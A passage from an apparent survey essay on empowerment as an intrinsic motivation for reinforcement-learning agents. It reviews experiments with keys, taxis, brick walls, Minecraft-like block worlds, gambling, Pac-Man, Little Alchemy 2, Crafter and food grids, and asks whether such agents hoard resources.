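Empowerment is highest around the key until the agent picks it up, and then highest near the door. The corridor with open ground shows the same pattern: empowerment peaks at cell 0 when the agent doesn't have the key and rises towards the door when it does. An image also shows whether the key is still on the floor, so some of the attraction may again come from control over the key itself.

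*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* traces the agent's path through the lava maze and away from the predator, but for the key and door it gives only the map. The map shows where an agent would want to be at each stage, but not whether its greedy planner would pick up the key in between. A greedy agent can walk to a key and then have no reason to take it, as in the corridor.

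### Gateways and the taxi

Like an open doorway, a key and its door give the agent access to states it can't otherwise reach. Jung and colleagues' main example is their taxi world, a standard test problem for learning agents, in which a passenger serves as the key.

A passenger waits at one of the four marked stops on the taxi's grid and wants to go to another. Besides its four moves, the taxi has a pick-up action, which works only where the passenger is waiting, and a drop-off action, which works only at the destination with the passenger on board. The taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination together give 500 states. After a delivery, the taxi starts again from the centre with a new passenger.

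Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for all of these states. The corners generally scored low and the centre high, as in any room. But a waiting passenger raised empowerment at the stop and in cells up to two steps away. From further away, the agent cannot reach the passenger and pick them up within three steps, so the passenger does not affect empowerment.

When the passenger was on board, the extra empowerment moved to the destination and the cells around it. The gain was larger there because a delivery also moves the taxi to the centre of the grid, faster than it could otherwise get there. Although nobody had given the agent a task, the places with extra empowerment were the ones a taxi driver would need to visit.

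They didn't run an agent on this map, but they expected that one following it would find the important states sooner than one wandering at random. It is less clear whether the agent would drop the passenger off, because the taxi gains empowerment at the destination from being able to do so and loses that option once it does.

Jung and colleagues warn that empowerment typically reveals a gateway only if the gateway is within the agent's horizon. On a pendulum, empowerment changes smoothly, so an agent can follow gradual increases towards a distant peak. A gateway is an irregularity, so empowerment may not rise towards it from farther away. They suggest that selectively extending action sequences could help by lengthening the agent's effective horizon.

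Suppose the agent in the corridor senses only its position, and not whether it has the key. With a horizon of three or four steps, it has four outcomes in every cell while it is empty-handed, so the key doesn't attract it. The key first makes a difference at five steps, and only in cell 0, where the agent has just enough steps to pick it up and get through the door. An agent at the locked door would need a horizon of eight steps for the key to make a difference: three to reach it, one to pick it up and four to come back and go through.

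An agent whose sensor registers the key notices it sooner, but because the key is an object it can pick up. It would respond the same way if there were no door.

### Keys in tasks with a reward

In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) gave learning agents two tasks with keys and one with unlocked doors. The tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds in which the agent sees only a 7 × 7 area, mostly in front of it. In each task, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that.

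- **MultiRoom** has three small rooms joined by closed but unlocked doors, with the goal in the third.
- **DoorKey** has two rooms with a locked door between them. The agent must find the key, open the door and walk to the goal on the other side.
- **KeyCorridor** has a key behind one door and a ball behind another, locked one. The agent earns its reward by picking up the ball.

The experiment compared three agents. The baseline used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard learning method, and received only the reward for the goal. A "curious" agent also received a bonus for sensor readings that a neural network reconstructed poorly after compression, which tend to be unfamiliar ones.

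The third agent's bonus was inspired by empowerment. Two networks predicted the agent's next sensor reading, one from the current reading alone and the other from the current reading and the agent's action. The bonus was how much knowing the action improved the prediction. Under some assumptions about the networks, the bonus grows with the mutual information between the action and the next reading, which is a lower bound on one-step empowerment. The bonus measures control that the agent actually exerts, so it is closer to effective than to potential empowerment. Massari and colleagues multiplied it by one ten-thousandth or less before adding it to the reward for the goal.

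Each agent trained ten times on each task. The measure was how many time steps it needed before its average reward over eight episodes reached 1. Runs that never got there counted as ten million steps.

| Mean steps to success (millions) | A2C | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| DoorKey | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| KeyCorridor | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

In DoorKey, the baseline and the empowerment-inspired agent each solved the task in nine of ten runs, and the curious agent solved it in all ten. The other success rates can be partly inferred from the averages, since a single failed run would raise an agent's mean to at least 1 million. All three agents had lower means than that in KeyCorridor, so they must have succeeded in every run. The same is true of the two agents with bonuses in MultiRoom, where the baseline probably failed several times.

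The empowerment bonus helped most where there was no key. In MultiRoom, the agent learned about ten times as fast as the baseline, though only half as fast as the curious agent. In DoorKey, it learned no faster than the baseline, even when Massari and colleagues left out the run in which both agents failed.

In KeyCorridor, the empowerment-driven agent was significantly faster than both the baseline and the curious agent, but its advantage over the baseline is significant only in a one-sided test. Massari and colleagues chose the direction of that test after looking at the learning curves. Their p-value of 0.041 would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test, above their threshold of 0.05. The advantage over the curious agent is much clearer, with a p-value of 0.001.

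None of this shows an agent collecting a key for the sake of empowerment. An agent can't earn the reward in DoorKey without the key, and the baseline learned to fetch it without any bonus. The bonus also covers only one step, so it can reward the agent for standing where a pick-up will have a visible effect, but the room behind the door is many steps away. The agent could connect the key with that room only through its learning algorithm, which adds up later rewards.

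### Fetching a key for someone else

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot fetches a key to increase the power of a simulated human. The measure of power is related to empowerment:

W = log₂ Σ (probability that the human can reach goal g)²

The sum runs over all the goals the human might have. If the human can reach k goals with certainty and no others, W is log₂ k, as with an outcome count. Squaring the probabilities gives unreliable goals less weight, so a goal the human reaches half the time adds only a quarter as much to the sum as a certain one.

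In the experiment, a locked door separated the human from part of a small gridworld, and the human couldn't open it. Every open cell was a possible goal, and the robot didn't know which one the human wanted. In all five training runs, the robot learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way so the human could pass.

W excludes the robot's own options and the key in its hand, so the key is valuable only for the cells it opens. The agent in the corridor, by contrast, also valued being able to hold the key or put it down.

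The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which such a robot would accumulate things. It opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control parts of the world. The human can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the human can't use would only delay the next box. It ends up with more switches than the human as a by-product of its work, but never seeks one just to have more.

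### What a second key would add

An agent that fetches a key and keeps it is collecting an item, the third of the four grades. In Ji and colleagues' grid, the agent collects one key for the access it gives. A second key to the same lock would open no further cells, and it would add no outcomes if the first key doesn't wear out and the sensor registers only whether the agent has a key.

If the sensor counts keys, a second key adds outcomes, but this doesn't favour having more keys. Suppose the corridor contains two identical keys and the agent, with its three-step horizon, is in cell 0.

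| Keys in hand | Keys on the floor | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 |

The agent has the most reachable outcomes when it holds one key and the other is on the floor within reach, because it can immediately pick up the second key or drop the first. It would not pick up the second key. It also would not go to the door, even with open ground beyond the door, because the first step away from the spare key reduces its reachable outcomes from 10 to 9.

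## Laying bricks and reshaping terrain

An agent that can lay bricks or dig can raise its empowerment by changing the terrain. It can close off routes that bring danger and make new ones, whereas a key only opens a route that already exists.

### A wall against lava

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* includes two settings in which an agent lays bricks to hold back lava. In the maze described earlier, the agent walls off a corridor. In the other setting, a single corridor, it builds a wall as lava flows towards it. The paper shows pictures of what the agent did in both settings but doesn't report a success rate.

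A wall can raise empowerment even though it blocks cells. An example made for this text shows why. A corridor one cell wide is closed at its left end, and its cells are numbered from 1 at that end. The agent can step left or right, stand still, or lay a brick in the next cell to the right. After each action, the lava advances one cell to the left unless a brick stops it. The agent looks five steps ahead, and the table gives the number of cells in which it could be alive after those steps.

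| Next action | Agent in cell 4, lava from cell 8 | Agent in cell 5, lava from cell 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lay a brick | 4 | 5 |
| Stand still | 4 | 0 |
| Step left | 4 | 4 |
| Step right | 5 | 0 |

A greedy agent first steps right, towards the lava, and then lays a brick in cell 6. Without lava, the brick would cut the agent's reach from 10 cells to 5 and reduce its empowerment by one bit. But with lava on the way, the agent will lose the cells beyond the brick whatever it does, and the brick saves the five on the agent's side.

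The agent also gains nothing by building early, because the empowerment calculation already includes the cells a brick would save, as long as the agent can still lay it in time. Building closer to the lava encloses more room, so the agent goes as far as it safely can and builds at the last moment. This is risky if the lava is less predictable than it is in the agent's model.

In the published experiments, the agent's sensor is an image that shows the bricks. As with the movable boxes, the agent can therefore gain some empowerment even from bricks that block nothing. The results don't separate this effect from the protection the wall provides.

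*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* mentions laying a brick as one of the extra actions an agent may have, but does not specify where the bricks come from, how many there are or whether the agent has to gather any. The agent in the maze had nine actions instead of the usual five. The four extra actions could be laying a brick in each direction, though this is a guess. If the agent can produce a brick at any time, it has no reason to collect them. The experiments show an agent building, but they don't test whether it would gather building material.

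### A world made of earth

The block world that Salge and colleagues published in 2014 does specify where the material comes from. It is a three-dimensional grid inspired by the game Minecraft, in which every location is empty or holds a block of earth or the agent. The agent has twelve actions:

- It can move north, east, south or west. If a block is in the way and the space above that block is free, the agent climbs onto it.
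- It can act on any of the six neighbouring locations, including those above and below. With empty hands, it takes the block there. With a block in hand, it places the block there if the location is empty.
- It can do nothing.
- It can destroy the block it is holding.

The agent falls if nothing is under it, but earth blocks stay where they are, so they can hang in the air. The agent's inventory holds at most one block.

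When Salge and colleagues calculated empowerment, they compared outcomes only by the agent's x, y and z coordinates. The block in the agent's hand and the arrangement of the earth don't count as outcomes. But the agent uses its knowledge of the whole world to predict what its actions will do, so blocks matter to it through the places they let it reach.

In another small example calculated for this text, an agent with empty hands on an endless floor too hard to dig can reach 13 locations in two steps. With a block in hand, it can also place the block on any of its four sides and climb onto it, which makes 17 locations and raises its empowerment from 3.70 to 4.09 bits. The increase comes entirely from the climb, because this sensor records only the agent's position. Being able to pick up the key added outcomes in the corridor example, but picking up a block adds none by itself here.

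The horizon was 15 steps. Twelve actions give about 15 quadrillion sequences of that length, so the agent tried 1,000 random ones from each state it was considering and counted the different locations where they ended. It chose actions greedily and broke ties at random.

Salge and colleagues tested how many outcomes such a sample misses, using artificial cases with ten possible outcomes. By their formula, 50 samples find almost all ten if they are equally likely, but only 4.6 on average if one has a 91% probability and the others 1% each. The agent therefore favours states whose outcomes are easy to reach by many routes. The estimates also vary from turn to turn, which sometimes lets the agent leave a position whose neighbours would all have lower exact values.

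Sampling also makes holding a block look more valuable. Suppose the agent can reach new ground by taking a block, placing it and stepping onto it. A random sequence has a 1 in 1,728 chance of starting with those three actions, so 1,000 samples would contain 0.6 such sequences on average. Once the agent holds the block, only two specific actions remain, and the average rises to about 7. Picking up the block therefore brings the new ground into the estimate, even if that ground was already within the 15-step horizon.

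### Three bodies, three landscapes

*Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, a short report by Salge and Polani (2013), used an earlier version of the block world. The world was 3 × 3 × 10 with earth in the lower half, and the agent used 10,000 sampled sequences instead of 1,000. After about 100 steps, it had built something like a staircase to the upper levels. An agent that chose its actions at random left the earth nearly unchanged, so the ability to dig and place blocks does not by itself explain the stairs. In a world packed with earth, the empowered agent dug tunnels, taking blocks and destroying them.

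In 2014, Salge and colleagues gave the same controller three different bodies. Each agent started on top of five layers of earth in a 3 × 3 × 8 world and acted for 1,000 turns.

The climbing agent, which followed the standard rules, usually dug down first and then used the blocks to build stairs upwards. The hole generally served as a staircase too. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, and the agent then stayed at the top of the stairs. Its behaviour varied more than the other two agents' did, probably because many of its actions led to states with similar empowerment, so the choice between them depended on sampling noise.

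The non-climbing agent could not step up onto a block and usually stayed where it was. It could have dug down, but it would have had no way back up. Its estimated empowerment still included most of the locations below it, because it could have gone to any one of them. The agent kept these options open by not digging, as it does when it delays laying a brick. Salge and colleagues point to a proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent could return.

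The flying agent could move up and down freely, so blocks were only obstacles. It dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the earth it removed. This was slow because each level took three actions: taking the block, moving down and destroying the block. The agent often left the corners standing, because clearing them would have added too little empowerment to justify leaving the middle.

Salge and colleagues then estimated how much empowerment each landscape would give an agent with a different body in the same position. The climbing and flying agents each had more empowerment in their own landscape than in the other's. The non-climbing agent had less than the other two even in the landscape it had shaped for itself. These comparisons come from typical runs rather than averages over many runs, but the differences in behaviour fit what each body can do with a block.

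An agent that reshapes terrain can also help other agents. If it builds stairs, another agent with the same body can climb them, whereas walking to the centre of a maze does nothing for an agent that later enters at the edge. Salge and Polani suggest that a group of agents, each pursuing its own empowerment, could restructure a world to their common benefit in this way. They didn't test the idea, and it has a limit when agents have different bodies, since the flying agent would destroy the blocks that a climbing agent needs.

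### Bridges, islands, caves and dams

Two more experiments by Salge and colleagues added lava, the only liquid in the block world. An agent next to lava dies, and its moves then have no effect. Lava flows down into any empty space below it and spreads sideways over earth.

In the first of these experiments, a stream of lava divided a 5 × 6 × 5 world, and the agent started on the smaller side. Nearly every agent built a bridge straight away. It took a block of earth from one step away from the stream, since digging right beside the lava would have killed it, then placed the block over the middle of the stream and crossed to the larger side. It also usually avoided removing the blocks that contained the lava.

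Salge and colleagues conclude that the agent picks up the block because holding it gives more options, and puts it down because the bridge then gives more still. This is a reasonable reading because the planner is greedy, so each step should have been worthwhile when the agent took it. But they don't report the empowerment values for the individual steps, and sampling noise could have led the agent to take a step with no gain.

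After the crossing, the agents behaved much less alike. Further stairs and holes added less empowerment than the bridge had, so the agents had less reason to prefer one over another.

The last experiment started with a block of lava above ground in one corner of an 8 × 3 × 7 world and the agent in the opposite corner. The lava spread every five turns. At first the agent moved towards the middle, dug a little and placed blocks here and there. The estimated number of reachable locations was between 55 and 65 for every action, a difference of at most 0.24 bits, so sampling noise could easily change how the actions ranked. From about turn 10, the lava cut off more of the sampled sequences, the estimates fell, and the agent began to respond to the lava.

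Its response usually took one of three forms:

- **An island.** The agent put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on it, sometimes adding bridges to other blocks nearby. This was the most common result. In many runs the island was small, and on a single block the agent sometimes did nothing more.
- **A cave.** The agent dug a hole, closed it above its head with a block and excavated tunnels underneath. Its empowerment was very low when it first dropped in, then rose well above that of an agent on an island.
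- **A dam.** The agent combined raised blocks with a trench, which stopped the spread and preserved part of the surface.

No agent died in about 50 observed runs. Salge and colleagues give the order of the first two strategies but no counts. They note that an agent trained with a large penalty for touching lava would also have avoided it. But that agent would have had no reason to dig tunnels once it was safe, whereas the empowerment-driven agent kept enlarging its space.

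The dam depended on blocks that the agent had put down before the lava was a threat. Salge and colleagues describe that earlier placement as mostly incidental, so the agent was using blocks that happened to be in the right places, not ones it had stockpiled. This is the case most easily mistaken for foresight.

### Later block worlds

The group returned to the block world in 2018 with a faster way of estimating empowerment. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* keeps the twelve actions, the one-block inventory and the position-only sensor. The agent now spends more of its search on opening moves that have already led to new locations, instead of sampling action sequences evenly.

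The paper tests this on a bridge like the one described earlier, leading from a small platform surrounded by lava to a much larger area. With a horizon of ten steps, there are about 62 billion possible action sequences, and the agent must begin with four exact moves to cross. The best version of the new method started towards the bridge in 52% of 100 runs, compared with 2% for the sampling method used in 2014. Because the bridge was already there, the test measures how well the agent searches and doesn't show whether it would build one.

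The larger area attracts the agent because it has more room and because the agent can dig there for blocks to climb on. Earth in the ground therefore adds to the agent's empowerment before the agent takes any of it. An agent that moves to such a place is seeking a resource in a weak sense, but it doesn't need to carry the resource away, since its options depend on being able to reach the earth when it needs it.

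The most recent example of building comes from agents that Ji and colleagues trained in Crafter in 2026. Early in training, an agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. They call this a house and describe it as a defence. This behaviour is from a single training run.

This house is harder to explain through empowerment than the dam, because Ji and colleagues computed empowerment over the agent's inventory, which includes neither walls nor the ground they protect. The house could still help indirectly, since an agent that survives the night can keep controlling what it holds. But placing a plant or a table also uses up materials, which changes the inventory directly. Some of the "building" might therefore be the agent exercising control over its stock, with a shelter as the by-product. An experiment that made placed objects useless against enemies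 could distinguish between these explanations.

Ji and colleagues also ran an agent in BuilderBench, a simulated workspace with a gripper and three cubes, where empowerment covered only the cubes' positions. The agent moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and its learned skills knocked them in different directions from that position. Ji and colleagues report no construction. Being able to sense and move blocks is evidently not enough to produce structures, at least in that setting, where moving a cube doesn't let the gripper reach anywhere new.

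In their 2014 article, Salge and colleagues suggested giving the agent in the block world a sensor that also registers the blocks directly around it. They expected this to encourage a greater variety of structures. It probably would, but the agent could then gain empowerment by rearranging the earth beside it even when the result was useless. Its structures would therefore be weaker evidence that it was improving its access to the world.

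### Clearing, building and keeping

An agent may pick up a block to remove an obstacle, to build a step or a wall, or to save it for later. The experiments support some of these explanations much more strongly than others.

| What the agent does with a block | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clears it out of the way | The flying agent's shaft, the tunnels and the cave | Clear, since the agent often destroyed the blocks it took |
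| Uses it as a step or a wall | The stairs, the bridge, the island, the dam and the brick walls | Clear from the finished structures |
| Keeps it for later | The block on its way to the lava stream | Only for the short time before the agent placed it |

Salge and colleagues don't report the share of turns on which an agent held a block, how long it held one, or whether it had one when a run ended. A climbing agent at the top of its stairs might have been holding a block for hundreds of turns, or not at all. Even a full record of the inventory would not settle whether agents stockpile, because taking a block both fills the agent's hand and leaves a hole. An agent that gains empowerment from the hole may hold the block only because it has not yet found a reason to put it down or destroy it.

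Most of this behaviour belongs to the second grade, moving objects without keeping them. The bridge comes closest to the third grade, item collection, which requires an agent to take an object because holding it widens the agent's reach. The agent met that test if Salge and colleagues are right about why it picked up the block. But it gave the block up within a few steps, because placing it in the lava was more useful than holding it.

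The agent could hold only one block at a time, so these experiments could not have shown it carrying a reserve even if empowerment had favoured one. It could have piled up earth on the ground, but with the sensor used, a pile could raise empowerment only through the locations it let the agent reach, not through the number of blocks in it. In the 3 × 3 × 8 world, two blocks are enough to climb from the original surface to the top layer, because the second can hang in the air beside the first. More blocks can make other locations near the top reachable, but only once the agent has placed them.

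## Money, food and crafted items

The agents in the block world could carry only one block at a time, yet the papers that introduced empowerment justify it with examples of things that people and animals accumulate. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* uses the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a bank account. More sugar lets the bacterium live longer and so reach more places to reproduce, and "to a person more money means more opportunities and more options". In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues add the rule of thumb that anyone who doesn't know what to do should choose actions that lead to more status, power, money and control.

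Neither paper has an experiment with a stock of anything. One contains only the box and the maze. The other comes closer to the sugar example, with a grid where a source in the middle gives off a signal that weakens with distance. For a given starting cell, an evolutionary search looks for the sensor that gives the agent the most four-step empowerment. The best sensor for an agent starting at the source gives it 4.32 bits, and the best for one starting 20 columns and 20 rows away gives 2.81 bits. The agent can't eat or store the signal, and it has more control near the source only because the signal there gives it more information about where it has moved.

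The link between empowerment and wealth was therefore an analogy. Evidence for it has to come from later work in which the agent's state includes a quantity, such as an amount of money or food.

### A gambler who needs 16 units

In the Gambler's Problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a gambler has a balance of whole units and must stake at least one unit on every bet. A win adds the stake to the balance and a loss removes it. The game ends when the gambler reaches a target or goes bankrupt. In the version Anthony studied, the target was 16 units and the gambler had a 40% chance of winning each bet.

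With such poor odds, it is best to bet as few times as possible. Bold play, one optimal policy, stakes everything when the balance is 8 or less, and just enough to reach 16 when the balance is higher. From 8 units, bold play succeeds 40% of the time. Staking one unit at a time from the same balance would succeed less than 4% of the time, by the standard formula for such games.

Anthony chose the bets with soft-horizon empowerment, the method he also used for pushing boxes. It divides the horizon into n steps that the agent is about to take and m further steps that it only forecasts:

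1. It computes ordinary empowerment over all n + m steps, which gives every complete action sequence a probability.
2. For each possible opening of n steps, it adds up the information contributed by all the sequences that begin that way.
3. The agent carries out the opening with the largest total.

In the Gambler's Problem, n was 1, so each opening was a single bet.

Empowerment doesn't include a target, so Anthony built one into the world. A winning bet that reaches or passes 16 takes the gambler to a "paradise" state, where the balance starts at 16 and every later bet wins. According to Anthony, this state attracts the gambler because it can predict the result of each bet exactly and because a larger balance allows a wider choice of bets.

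When the agent forecast two further bets, it staked its whole balance except at balances of 6, 9 and 15, and its bets were optimal at 9 of the 15 possible balances. When it forecast three further bets, it followed bold play at every balance. Each version's policy was the same in all 100 runs.

At a balance of 12, the agent with the shorter forecast staked all 12 units, although the gambler enters paradise with 16 however large the winning bet is. This gave it a 40% chance of success. The agent with the longer forecast staked 4 and kept 8 for a second attempt, which raises the chance to 64%. It kept this reserve only because doing so improved its chance of reaching the target.

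Without a target, the gambler's empowerment might keep rising with the balance, according to a calculation made for this text. If the gambler's sensor reads the balance, the change in the balance always shows the size of the stake, whether the bet won or lost. A gambler with b units can make b different bets, so one-step empowerment is log₂ b. The second unit adds 1 bit, but the sixteenth adds only 0.09 bits.

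Even so, a greedy agent with any balance above 2 would stake only the minimum, to try to preserve what it had. From a balance of 8, staking one unit leads to an average empowerment of 2.95 bits on the next turn, while staking everything leads to 1.60 bits because the agent usually ends up with nothing.

The bold bets therefore seem to come from the target, not from the value of money. The comparison isn't exact, because the greedy agent uses a different planner from Anthony's. The rules also force the gambler to bet every time, so the experiment can't show whether an agent with enough money would choose to seek more.

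### Pac-Man without the pills

Anthony's second game with soft-horizon empowerment is a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with no pills to collect and no score. Three ghosts chase the player through a maze. Each takes the shortest path to the player but avoids routes that another ghost is already using, so they tend to close in from several sides. Anthony measured how many steps the player survived, though the player had no instruction to survive.

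He varied n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4, and ran 100 games from each of three starting positions. Without a forecast (m = 0), the player didn't try to avoid the ghosts, and increasing n didn't help. It chose the action sequence that contributed most to its present empowerment, and a sequence that ended in capture counted as much as one that ended in safety. Forecasting even one further step helped it survive longer, because a captured player can no longer move. Survival generally improved as m increased.

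The agents described earlier avoided death without this kind of forecast because their planners compared the empowerment of the states the agents could move to. Anthony's player chose among action sequences, so it needed the second horizon to account for what happened after each sequence.

The player also developed a habit that Anthony at first took for a programming error. When only one ghost was nearby, the player often moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost was directly behind it, then led the ghost around. A ghost directly behind the player is completely predictable, and the player can partly control where it goes. The player can also let the ghost catch it at any moment, which counts as one more option.

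This is similar to staying beside a movable box. The player tries to keep the ghost within reach because it can influence what the ghost does, but the maze contains nothing to gather. The game might have been a good test of collecting if Anthony had kept the pills and eating them had changed what the player could do.

### An inventory that only grows

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) examines people collecting elements in the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and a longer chain of combinations leads to life and then to a human. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything.

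The data covered 29,493 players and about 4.7 million attempted combinations. On average, a player tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 of the 720 elements. Nine players found all 720.

Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce when combined with every other element in the game, not as channel capacity. A human leads to 83 others, including a hacker and a ninja, while an alien leads only to a UFO. This measure resembles an outcome count, but it includes combinations with elements the player hasn't found yet. It also scores each element separately, so it doesn't measure how much the element adds to the player's collection.

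Players don't know these numbers, so Brändle and colleagues approximated players' intuitions with neural networks trained on word meanings and parts of the game's structure. They then used a regression to compare each combination a player tried with a random one that was also available. Players tended to choose combinations with higher predicted empowerment (coefficient 0.38) and elements they had used less often (0.22). They were also more likely to keep playing after finding empowering elements.

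Part of this result could come from players trying to make combinations that work. A failed combination produces nothing and has no empowerment, so a player who only avoided failures would also appear to seek empowerment. Brändle and colleagues therefore ran another comparison, in which both combinations worked or both failed. This time they took empowerment values from the game's true structure, and the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. The effect was still clearly different from zero, but with over four million attempts even a weak tendency would be. Empowerment probably influenced players' choices, but less than the main result suggests.

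Another experiment used two simplified versions of an earlier game in the series. One kept the pictures and names, while the other scrambled the pictures and used meaningless names but kept the same underlying combinations. Empowerment predicted choices in the first version, with a coefficient of 0.30, but there was no sign that players sought it in the second (−0.05). People can apparently favour empowering objects only when they have some idea what those objects lead to. Participants in both versions were paid for new elements, unlike the players of the online game.

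None of this shows that players are maximising empowerment, because someone who wants to make a solar cell, or to learn how the game works, may also favour elements that lead to many others. Brändle and colleagues mention both possibilities and leave them for later work.

They also ran a program that chose combinations by their true empowerment values. In 200 attempts it discovered more elements than human players did, though, unlike them, it was given the game's structure. But discovering elements is a different goal from seeking empowerment. Another program always picked a combination that would produce something new, regardless of what the new element led to, so by definition it discovered elements as fast as the game allows.

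Combining two elements doesn't use them up, so players can collect more kinds of element but never need a second copy of one. They also can't drop elements, so a large inventory shows that someone has played for a long time, not that they chose to keep things.

### Wood, stone and tools

Crafter is the survival game in which Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek empowerment over their inventory. Players cut trees and mine stone, then use up these materials to make things like a crafting table. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared how 24 adults, 26 children and several learning agents explored a slightly simplified version of the game. The people played for up to 20 minutes and were not told of any goal.

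Lidayan and colleagues do use channel capacity. They compute one-step empowerment for each state and add up the results:

E = Σ over states s of [max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)]

The probabilities come from what each player experienced, and the calculation assigns low empowerment to states the player never explored. A state consists of what the player is facing, the inventory, and any increase in health, food, water or energy since the previous state. The calculation leaves out ordinary movement.

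Human players with higher total empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making a tool. So did players with higher entropy, which here measures how varied a player's states were. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the better guide early in exploration and empowerment later.

The steady rise is hard to interpret because the total is a sum over states, which grows as a player discovers more of them. Suppose a player stands in front of a tree and can only chop or wait. If the state records the amount of wood, the choice adds one bit to the total for each amount, so a player who tries both actions with zero to four pieces adds five bits. If the state records only whether the player has any wood, the same behaviour adds one bit, because after the first piece, chopping and waiting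 lead to the same state. So the total can increase with a player's stock even when no state gives more control than another.

The agents in the study weren't trained to maximise empowerment either. Lidayan and colleagues trained one to seek novelty, one to seek varied states and one to unlock achievements, each in 13 runs of a million steps. The novelty-seeking and achievement-seeking agents both reached higher total empowerment than the children. An agent can therefore reach high empowerment while pursuing something else, and the same may be true of people.

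A player needs enough wood in the inventory to make a crafting table, so gathering several pieces isn't necessarily hoarding. Detecting hoarding would require a count of what players gathered after they had enough for everything they could make. The study doesn't report that count. Its scores measure how many different achievements players unlocked and how much of the map they visited.

The agents trained by Ji and colleagues are better evidence because they did seek empowerment. However, Ji and colleagues computed empowerment over the inventory, which favoured gathering from the start.

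### Eating to keep moving

Food gives an agent energy, which it uses up as it moves. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used grids with food to test agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle, the drive for varied actions and states mentioned earlier. They argue that food and other rewards are a means to this end and not the goal of behaviour. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* gives the value of a state under this principle as

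V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ × [α × H(A | sₜ) + β × H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

Here H(A | sₜ) is how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is how unpredictable the result is once the agent has chosen. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

The formula has no term for food, but an agent that starves has no more choices. Suppose an agent chooses among five actions with equal probability until its energy runs out, with γ = 0.95, α = 1 and β = 0. The figures below are again calculated for this text.

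| Steps of energy left | Value (bits) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18.6 |
| 20 | 29.8 |
| 90 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 46.2 |
| No limit | 46.4 |

Ten more steps of energy are worth 11.2 bits to an agent with ten steps left, but only about 0.2 bits to one with 90. This agent would have good reason to eat before running out of energy, but very little reason to build up a large reserve.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* includes an experiment in which an agent had two food sources. The agent roamed widely and often switched between them while it had plenty of energy. When its energy fell to around 15 units, it moved more purposefully toward food.

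The empowerment-driven agent in the same experiment went to one food source and explored only a little around it. A third agent, which tried to minimise expected free energy, also settled near a single source. Expected free energy is a quantity from neuroscience, and in this experiment it was lower when the agent saved energy and got reliable observations.

The empowerment-driven agent may have stayed because its horizon was too short. A horizon of ten steps would have reached the other source, but it required too much computation. The four-room experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, in which the agent kept returning to the middle of a room after refilling its energy, has a similar limitation because its horizon was only five steps. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), the preprint of that study, says that empowerment-driven agents settle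 into deterministic behaviour in a world they know, which is another possible reason for staying in one place.

In one condition of the two-source experiment, food could also run out, which would seem to give an agent a reason to store some. The only way to store it was to eat it. Whether extra energy increases empowerment depends on the horizon and the sensor, as with fuel.

### Whether anyone hoards

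The cases differ in who makes the choices and in what there is to accumulate.

| Case | What guides the choices | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's Problem | Soft-horizon empowerment, with a target built into the world | Close to stockpiling, since the agent seeks more of what it has, but only to reach the target |
| Prey game | Soft-horizon empowerment | Positional option-keeping when the player flees, and moving objects without keeping them when it leads a ghost |
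| Little Alchemy 2 | People's own interests, which correlate with a count of what each element leads to | Resembles item collection, with no use for a second copy |
| Crafter, as Lidayan and colleagues studied it | People's own interests, and agents trained on other goals | Items gathered and used, but not because of empowerment as far as anyone can tell |
| Food grids | Empowerment, for the agent that stays near one source | Positional option-keeping, with stops to refill |

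An agent that refills before its energy runs out is replacing what it spends, so this isn't stockpiling, even though the agent takes more when it already has some. It would be stockpiling only if the agent went on to build up a larger reserve because it valued the quantity.

None of these studies shows an agent hoarding more than it can use, and most of them couldn't have shown it. The gambler had to keep betting, the prey game had nothing to collect, and the alchemists had no use for duplicates. Crafter is the best environment for testing this because players can gather more material than they need, but Lidayan and colleagues didn't train any agent to maximise empowerment.

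This negative result is based only on Anthony's two games and the studies of Little Alchemy, Crafter and food grids. The rest of the literature was not searched systematically for hoarding, so other experiments may include a clearer case.

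## When one more item adds empowerment, and when it adds nothing

Most of the published experiments could not have shown an agent hoarding, but the counting rule for deterministic worlds shows when an agent would have a reason to hoard. Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment with the examples that it is better to own a corkscrew than not, and that people would rather be rich than poor, because corkscrews and money leave a person better prepared. A second coin may buy something that one coin can't, but a second corkscrew doesn't let its owner open any more kinds of bottle.

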